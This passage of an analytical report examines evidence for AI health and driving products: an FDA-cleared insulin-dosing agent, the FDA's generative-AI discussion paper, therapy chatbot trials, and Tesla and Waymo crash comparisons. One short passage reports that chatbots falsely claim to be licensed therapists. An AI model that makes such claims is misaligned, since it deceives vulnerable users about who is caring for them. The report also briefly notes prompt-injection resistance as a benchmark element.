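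If every small software change needed a new 510(k), companies would delay fixes or bundle them into rare, large updates. A predetermined change control plan addresses this problem by letting the FDA examine the tests for a change before the company makes it.

UpDoc's plan covers changes to default settings and clinical definitions, new insulins, dosing features, the interface, and new ways to enter data. The FDA says the plan has six categories of change but lists only these five, and UpDoc's summary also has five. Every updated version must pass all of UpDoc's automated tests, keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave core clinical decisions unchanged. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

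The category for dosing features covers more than what UpDoc calls an expansion of existing workflow options "within the cleared dosing logic". The FDA's examples include counting carbohydrates and correcting for high blood sugar before a meal, which are both new ways to work out a dose. A deterministic formula can still be a bad one, and passing every software test shows only that the code follows it. The plan requires experts to review the changes but does not require clinical data.

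Neither summary mentions replacing or updating a language model. Under the clearance letter, UpDoc would need a new 510(k) for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety, but UpDoc first judges whether a change is that significant. This is harder to judge if another company supplies the model, because that company may update or withdraw it on its own schedule. The new version may be better on average but worse at understanding older patients with strong accents.

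UpDoc could test each new model on a fixed set of recorded conversations and compare its error rate with that of the version the FDA cleared, not just with that of the previous version. Innolitics has proposed running a test like this every night so that a device maker would notice if a supplier changed the model without telling anyone.

### The public record on other AI devices

UpDoc's thin public record isn't unusual for an AI device. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched the public summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles: fairness, performance across different sites, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

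Of the 519 summaries in the final analysis, 24.7% had no evidence on any of the six, and none covered them all. Robustness was covered most often, in 57.6% of summaries. The share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025, which is a bad sign for products that patients use alone at home.

The audit probably understates how many summaries lack evidence. Salih and colleagues excluded 586 of their 1,105 summaries because they found no relevant evidence in them. Counting those as having none raises the share without evidence from about a quarter to almost two thirds. The missing evidence may still exist in confidential files, which a doctor choosing between two products can't see. The audit therefore measures what companies and the FDA disclose, not how well the devices work.

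Recalls don't fill the gap. In one count, there were 43 recalls among 903 AI-enabled devices (4.8%), less than half the rate that Dhawan and colleagues found for 510(k) devices in general. But many AI devices are newer, so their faults have had less time to emerge. A wrong output can also be harder to notice than a broken part. If an insulin app transcribes a spoken reading incorrectly and the patient's blood sugar is too high or too low overnight, both the patient and the doctor may attribute it to what the patient ate.

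### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence the agency expects from companies. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

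The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The least independent software gives general information, such as a heart risk score. More independent software directs the user toward a particular action or acts under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent acts alone. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

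Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA examples in which advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, but advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Directive advice is still directive if the software adds "talk to your doctor." The FDA may also rate software for patients as riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

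UpDoc's position on this grid depends on what counts as the function. If the language model only collects data, UpDoc looks fairly safe. If the conversation and the dose are one function, the app is close to the FDA's high-risk example. The second reading seems better, because the FDA says it would evaluate the final product as the user receives it, not the model alone.

Companies would first test the finished product on benchmarks. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to the product's use and risk:

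| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Sends urgent cases for help without sending everyone |
| Staying within scope | Resists manipulation and prompt injection but still answers proper requests |
| Handling uncertainty | Avoids false confidence and defers to clinicians when it should |
| Clinical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and knows which drugs interact |
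| Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion |
| Calculation | Converts units correctly and notices implausible values |
| Communication | Uses language patients understand and doesn't pressure them |
| Reliability | Gives consistent answers in repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Works for people with different accents, dialects and literacy levels |
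| Acting as an agent | Notices tool errors and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

Several of these would apply to UpDoc's conversational layer, especially the tests of accents and implausible values. The people or programs grading the answers would have to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. The FDA also recognizes that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

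Benchmarks can't show how patients will behave, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results in clinical settings, in order of increasing rigor:

1. run the software on records of real patients' inputs
2. run it alongside real care with its outputs hidden, known as shadow deployment
3. have trained actors play patients
4. have clinicians judge its handling of real cases
5. follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial

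Some products would not need the last step. For UpDoc, shadow deployment would answer the main open question. A nurse could take readings from 100 patients each day while the agent listened and filled in its own record. After 30 days, UpDoc would have 3,000 pairs of entries to compare, and no patient would have received a dose based on the agent's record.

The FDA has not said how much of this evidence each level of risk would require. Covington also points out that the grid has no stated connection to Classes I, II and III. A company that accepts every principle in the paper may still not know whether its product needs a trial.

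### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

Innolitics strongly favors this trade, which would also make its clients' products cheaper to launch. It argues that a study done months before launch examines one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring covers the versions people use. The argument is stronger for software than it was for hip implants, because a company can withdraw a faulty model in minutes, while removing a faulty implant requires surgery.

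But monitoring finds rare errors slowly. Suppose patients have 100,000 conversations a month with an agent, one in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, and clinicians review a random 1% of the conversations. They will see a dangerous mistake about every ten months, and in that time about 100 patients will have experienced one. Reviewers can do better by choosing conversations that preceded a sharp drop in blood sugar, but only if the agent recorded the drop correctly. Relying on monitoring instead of testing before launch makes little sense for common errors either, since a few thousand test conversations would find them.

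Monitoring also needs someone willing to act on the results, and for years DePuy was unwilling to. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

The FDA may be reluctant to make the trade anyway. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency suggested something similar in earlier guidance on other devices but has seldom wanted to do it in practice. She adds that the agency might need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring. Current quality rules call for new checks when a company changes a design, but a generative AI product's performance can drift without any deliberate change.

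For models supplied by another company, the FDA suggests contracts and technical controls that would let a device maker detect and respond to updates. It also proposes a voluntary file in which the developer could confidentially describe the model's training data, its known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A device maker could create some incentive by refusing to use a model without such a file, but a small start-up has little leverage over OpenAI or Google.

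The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed its attention to monitoring, which she thinks is still too loose. At an FDA committee meeting in November 2024, Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued that some generative AI devices should start in Class III or face a new, more rigorous route. That would require UpDoc to show directly that its agent was safe, rather than rely on comparison with a dose calculator.

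The FDA's proposals would not cover ordinary chatbots that people consult about their health, which Owens considers one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when their makers don't market them for health.

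## Therapy chatbots tested in randomized trials

Most chatbots that people use for emotional support reach the public without FDA review, but researchers have tested several of them in randomized trials. These chatbots do little except talk, so they are simpler than a shopping agent or a robot. But people use them alone, at home and often when upset, which makes them a good test of whether trials can support safety claims about consumer products.

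### Therabot

Dartmouth College researchers began developing Therabot in 2019. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), early models trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote its own training dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

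In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and none for the next four, and the other 104 to a waitlist. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot.

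Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, while concerns about body image and weight fell by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders. These figures include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waitlist, so access to Therabot accounted for about 3.5 points of the drop.

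Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group that saw therapists, so his comparison relies on other studies, with different patients and control groups.

### What the control group received

Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist tends to make the chatbot look more effective than it is. People on the waitlist know they are getting nothing, and some may put off seeking other help until their turn comes. Chatbot users know they are getting treatment, expect to feel better and rate their own symptoms. The renal denervation trials showed how much of an apparent benefit can disappear when patients don't know which treatment they received.

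In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), for three weeks 44 adults used a therapy app called ChatMind, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. On one depression scale, the ChatMind group did better than the untreated group by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT group did better than the untreated group by 0.44. Neither chatbot group did significantly better than the untreated group on a second depression scale, or on anxiety or well-being.

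A company whose therapy chatbot beats a waitlist therefore can't assume that the therapy design caused the benefit. The trial also doesn't show that the two chatbots work equally well. Its groups were so small that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the chatbots only if that difference was about 0.56 standard deviations, which is larger than either chatbot's advantage over no treatment.

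An earlier trial of Limbic Care, a therapy app, gave the control group digital workbooks with CBT exercises. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) found that the app was 2.4 times as engaging as the workbooks but only as effective over six weeks. The app might have looked much more effective if the control group had been on a waitlist instead.

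One of the largest trials of 2026 had both a waitlist and an active comparison. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Kai reduced anxiety by about two points more than either alternative. The average scores appear in Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which analyzes 977 students in what appears to be the same trial:

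| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Depression at the start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among Kai's users and rose by 1.16 on the waitlist, so more than half of the gap came from the waitlist group getting worse. The comparison is still fair, because random assignment exposes both groups to the same exams and bad news. But a company that advertised a two-point fall in anxiety would be wrong. The comparison with group therapy is also less impressive because this group therapy did no better than the waitlist on anxiety.

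Other trials found no clear benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested the chatbot Wysa on patients waiting for therapy in London. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, anxiety fell among people who received CBT from an AI or a peer counselor, but neither did significantly better than no treatment in the main analysis.

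Volunteers may also like chatbots more than other people do. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen the AI. A trial that recruits people who want a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about patients whose clinic or insurer offers them one instead of a therapist.

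### Limbic's blinded ratings

Limbic, the company behind Limbic Care, also makes software that adds clinical reasoning to general-purpose language models. Its researchers tested this software in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 227 people to live, unscripted sessions with an ordinary model, a model with Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had conducted each session.

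The models with Limbic's software scored 43% higher than the ordinary models on a standard scale of CBT skill, and also beat the human therapists. Because the raters were blinded, they could not favor a therapist for being human or a machine, so the scores are good evidence of conversational skill. But the scale measures how well someone conducts a session, not whether the patient recovers. The participants' own ratings showed no significant difference between the AI and the human therapists.

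To measure recovery, Rollwage and colleagues used field data from 8,920 app users. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to Limbic's software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Exposure was not randomized. The software does more during structured therapy sessions, so people who kept attending them got more exposure, and they may have kept attending because they were already improving. Some users were also seeing human therapists.

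The clinicians preferred Limbic's agents to ordinary models 83% of the time on criteria that included avoiding harm. That judgment is relative, so a company can't convert it into a rate of dangerous replies. Even if all 227 people had used Limbic's software and none had received a dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3% of participants by the rule of three.

### The staff behind the chatbot

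In the Therabot trial, researchers reviewed conversations and stood ready to intervene. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Therabot also showed users a button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line when it detected suicidal thoughts.

About 100 people used Therabot, so staff corrected one reply for every eight users, or roughly one for every 2,000 messages sent. If a million people used an unsupervised version in the same way and it made mistakes at the same rate, about 130,000 inappropriate replies would go uncorrected. Many would do no harm, but a company can't use the safety record of a supervised chatbot to sell an unsupervised one. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. According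 to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was in beta testing by July 2026, and its developers had founded a company to bring it to the public.

Keeping clinicians on staff to respond to alerts doesn't ensure that they reach the users who trigger them. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports on Sona, a chatbot that sends alerts to human clinicians. In the second phase of the study, 172 of 650 users (26.5%) triggered at least one alert over 30 days. Clinicians began trying to contact them within 12 minutes on average but reached only 73.

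That phase recruited people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. In the first phase, which had no such requirement, 13% of users reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire. At that rate, a company with a million users would have 130,000 people to call. A company that advertises human oversight should therefore report how many people its clinicians reach, not just how quickly they start calling. It should also search a sample of conversations that triggered no alert for warning signs the software missed, because a count of alerts leaves them out.

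### Rare harms and slow ones

If a chatbot encouraged suicide in one user in 10,000 each month, there would be a 99% chance of no such case in a one-month trial with Therabot's 106 users. A company with a million customers would still have about 100 cases every month.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found news reports of at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. Like the American reports on hip implants, these stories can't be used to calculate a rate, and they don't prove that the chatbot was the cause.

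Simulated conversations are a more practical way to look for dangerous replies before launch. A company can write thousands of conversations in which a user hints at suicide, including long ones where the hints come late, and have clinicians check how the chatbot responds. Glasner and colleagues cite a study of 29 chatbots in which none handled suicidal thoughts acceptably. Simulated conversations can't measure how often real users reach a crisis or what they do afterward, so field data are still necessary.

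Trials are better suited to detecting common harms that develop slowly, if researchers measure them. In a 28-day study run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to an AI for five minutes a day. Those who discussed personal matters became more willing to take personal problems to an AI and less willing to take them to other people.

The Therabot team counted it as a success that users formed a bond with the chatbot about as strong as the one patients form with therapists. A strong bond may keep people in treatment, but it may also replace human company. In the Kai trial, very lonely students used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely ones. Shoshani and colleagues found that lonely students also improved more, so heavy use isn't harmful in itself. To learn whether a chatbot is replacing human company, researchers would have to ask participants about their friendships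 as well as their symptoms.

The product tested in the trial also has to be the one on sale. Kuta and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the results came out. Rollwage and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing Limbic's software on four families of models and finding a similar improvement in each. This makes it more plausible that the benefit would remain after a change of model, though a new model could still introduce a new fault.

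### A trial with 106,000 women

Large trials of AI can be done, though companies might object that they are impractical. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists used AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, without causing more false alarms. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

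The trial could be this large because the women were already coming for screening. The researchers changed only how radiologists read the images, so the women had no app to learn and no daily questions to answer. The outcome was also clear, since a cancer missed at screening usually shows up later as a diagnosis in medical records.

Therapy chatbots have none of these advantages. The Wysa researchers screened 2,161 patients to find 76 they could randomly assign, and then lost track of 30. In the Kai trial, more than a third of the students didn't complete the three-month follow-up. People on a waitlist can also use ChatGPT, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the product's effects, good or bad.

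Consumer software companies have a different advantage because they can randomly assign different versions to millions of existing users. With users' consent, a company could test two crisis-response features this way and count how many people in each group contacted a helpline. This would show which version worked better, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot. To test that, the company could randomly delay access for some new users and pay both groups to answer follow-up surveys.

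Even the Swedish trial was inconclusive about uncommon outcomes. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A therapy chatbot trial could be just as large and still not show whether the product affects suicides.

### Wellness apps and the FDA

Few companies have to run these trials. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The agency infers this intention from the maker's statements, the product's design and how it is sold. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease is not a device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day."

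A chatbot sold to treat depression needs the FDA's permission, while one sold to help with stress may not, even if both would give the same person the same reply. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, think some companies are probably avoiding FDA review by calling their chatbots wellness products. As of November 2025, the agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

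Ash is a wellness chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A psychologist speaking for the company told an FDA committee that Ash helps with stress and relationships, repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them, and carries little risk. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen (2026) followed Ash users for four weeks but measured only how each person changed. The users started with below-average life satisfaction. People probably download such an app when they feel unusually bad, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of any improvement.

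Wellness companies can support their claims with randomized trials. *AI for Proactive Mental Health (2026)* reports one such trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. The app worked mainly by improving positive feelings. That result could support a claim about mood, but not one about treating depression.

At a meeting on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. The FDA then asked what would change if the company sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose people by itself, or offered it to children.

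The advisers were more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their view that waitlists "may not be ideal controls" and that independent investigators should run long trials. Some suggested requiring a chatbot working alone to perform as well as one with human involvement, which would address the gap in the Therabot trial.

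In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA favored control groups that receive something matching the product in every way except the therapy. For a chatbot, this could be a friendly conversational partner that avoids therapeutic techniques. Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT group came close to this design, but ChatGPT could give the same advice as a therapy app.

Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, told the committee that wellness can't be separated from treatment because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her objection is convincing for chatbots because users can raise any subject. A chatbot labeled for stress may have to answer someone who is suicidal, while a meditation recording stays within its labeled purpose whatever state the listener is in.

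### Field data before authorization

A month after the meeting, the FDA announced a pilot program called TEMPO. It lets selected makers of digital health devices, including ones for depression and anxiety, supply them to patients without first getting the usual authorization. In return, the makers collect real-world data and share it with the agency. The program works alongside a Medicare experiment that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions.

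TEMPO makes it more feasible for small companies to collect evidence, and it could reveal problems that a short trial would miss. But like Medtronic's registry, it has no built-in comparison group, so a company could record improvement in its patients even if its chatbot did nothing. Companies could cheaply add a comparison group by randomly choosing which patients start first.

### Chatbots that claim to be licensed

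Two researchers told the FDA's advisers that many general-purpose chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A chatbot can make this claim in answer to a user's question even if the company never wrote it.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to both cases. It prohibits wording in an AI system's advertising or "functionality" that implies a licensed person is providing the care, so a company can break the law through what its chatbot tells users. Illinois went further in August 2025 and barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it.

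The California rule is easier to apply than the FTC's because an AI has no license, so nobody has to weigh evidence about whether the claim is true. A company can test for violations by having simulated users ask the chatbot about its qualifications, including users who beg for a real therapist or ask the chatbot to play one.

The same approach would work for other facts an agent might misstate about itself, such as whether a human has checked its advice. It would be less useful for a chatbot that truthfully says it is an AI and then gives dangerous advice. Tobey and colleagues pointed out in February 2026 that none of the state laws restricting mental health and companion chatbots specifically addressed testing before sale.

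## Self-driving cars and safety claims based on miles driven

Car crashes are easier to detect than a therapy chatbot's worst failures, which may leave no trace. A crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. Governments have also counted crashes and miles for decades, so a company that calls its car safer than a human driver can compare it with a known crash rate. Tesla and Waymo both offer miles driven as evidence of safety. Tesla sells cars whose software can steer and brake while the owner watches the road, and Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's evidence is much stronger, mostly because of how it chose the human drivers for its comparison.

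### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising for using the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and for promising trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) notes that the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements began in May 2021 and still cannot.

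An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty, putting the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla had discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

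Tesla argued that the DMV had effectively approved the names by doing nothing despite knowing about them since 2014 and 2016, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). In February 2026, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved consumers were misled (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

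The DMV's delay may be unfair to Tesla, but it doesn't make the names accurate. Either side could have tested the argument about proof by asking new owners what they think the car will do if they look away for ten seconds. The answer matters for safety because many drivers trust partial automation too much, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers.

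Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can reserve particular words for vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. A company that uses a reserved word to sell any other vehicle commits an offense, whether or not a buyer believed it. The government consulted in 2025 on which words to reserve. A carmaker could still invent a suggestive name that isn't on the list, so the Act also makes it an offense to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself.

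### Tesla's miles per crash

Since 2018 Tesla has published the average distance its customers drive between crashes. For the third quarter of 2024 it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles without it, and compared both with a US average of one per 670,000 miles. A reader could easily conclude that Autopilot makes driving ten times as safe.

Even without Autopilot, Teslas went almost twice as far between crashes as the average American car, so something other than Autopilot must explain that difference. Critics point out that Teslas are newer than most cars, that their owners are not typical drivers, and that Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the national average includes many milder crashes.

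The result of a safety comparison can change greatly depending on which crashes are counted. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that human drivers in four cities had about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles off the freeways. On its public safety data page, Waymo estimates that human drivers where it operates have about 1.1 crashes per million miles in which their own car's airbag deploys. The two areas don't match exactly, but both figures describe average human drivers, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest a nearly fourfold difference in safety.

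Road type could explain much of the remaining gap between 1.29 and 7.08 million miles. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have few junctions, cyclists or pedestrians. On the city streets where Waymo operates, it would expect more than half of human drivers' injury crashes to be intersection, cyclist or pedestrian crashes. Tesla owners can also switch Autopilot off when the road gets difficult, so those harder miles are counted as miles driven without Autopilot.

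Tesla has answered some of these objections. It counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, so the crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. In late 2025 it began publishing separate Full Self-Driving figures for highways and other roads. This is an improvement, but the figures still don't account for differences in cars, drivers and neighborhoods.

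Tesla's figures also measure the software and a supervising human together. They could support a claim that people crash less when they use the system as instructed, but not a claim about how safely the car would drive without supervision. The Therabot trial had the same limitation because staff corrected the chatbot's replies.

### How Waymo chose its human drivers

Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons with human drivers in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. On its data page, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

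The human crash rate comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers included only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Without this weighting, they would be comparing cars that drive mostly downtown with people who do much of their driving in quiet suburbs.

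People also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo has to report every injury that anyone alleges. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. If so, the true number is 1.47 times the reported number (1/0.68), and Waymo raises the human injury rate by that factor. It does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both human drivers and robotaxis. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis would make robotaxis look about twice as bad as they are compared with human drivers.

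The table compares crashes involving Waymo's cars with the crashes its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance, regardless of who caused them. The 95% intervals are calculated from the crash counts and assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
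| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, one car running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

These intervals don't include uncertainty about unreported crashes, but that uncertainty can't reverse the result. Without any adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

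The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, as expected if Waymo's software drives well, because a car has limited control over who hits it from behind. But a car can raise the risk by braking more abruptly than other drivers expect. Waymo includes crashes in which another driver hits one of its stopped cars, so its results reflect at least part of that risk. It leaves out crashes that its cars may have contributed to without touching anyone, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. For example, if a Waymo stops suddenly and the two cars behind it collide with each other, neither data set includes the Waymo.

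### A check by insurers' researchers

The IIHS study covers fewer miles, but it is valuable because a company that chooses its own benchmark can choose a flattering one. Teoh and colleagues used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and built their own comparison with human drivers, but they relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

Researchers began with 977 self-driving car incidents from several companies and discarded about a quarter because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or there was no real crash, as when one car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

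Whether Waymo's driverless cars appear safer than human drivers depends on the filtering. Before filtering, they accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents. Over about 50 million miles, that is 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. After filtering, 64 incidents remained, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The judgments were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues could check them against police involvement. Police had been involved in 68% of the incidents judged reportable and 16% of the others.

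Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the estimate was based on only three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's later, larger count is better evidence about cyclists. It includes nine injuries, compared with the 65 that Waymo's benchmark predicts.

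The two analyses differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate there was 35% below the human rate, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses count different crashes, which explains part of the gap, but their human benchmarks also differ. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' analysis. Unreported crashes explain a factor of 1.47. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars work, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

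Waymo's weighting is the fairer method, since its cars do work in those districts, but it also makes the 90% figure less precise than it looks. Against the lower benchmark, with no adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's current San Francisco injury rate would still be lower than the human rate, but only by 47%.

City figures can also mislead because they rest on so few crashes. Teoh and colleagues' rate for Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Waymo's page shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

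### Empty cars, other roads and better drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using reports from all operators of driverless cars. Among crashes above a set level of severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

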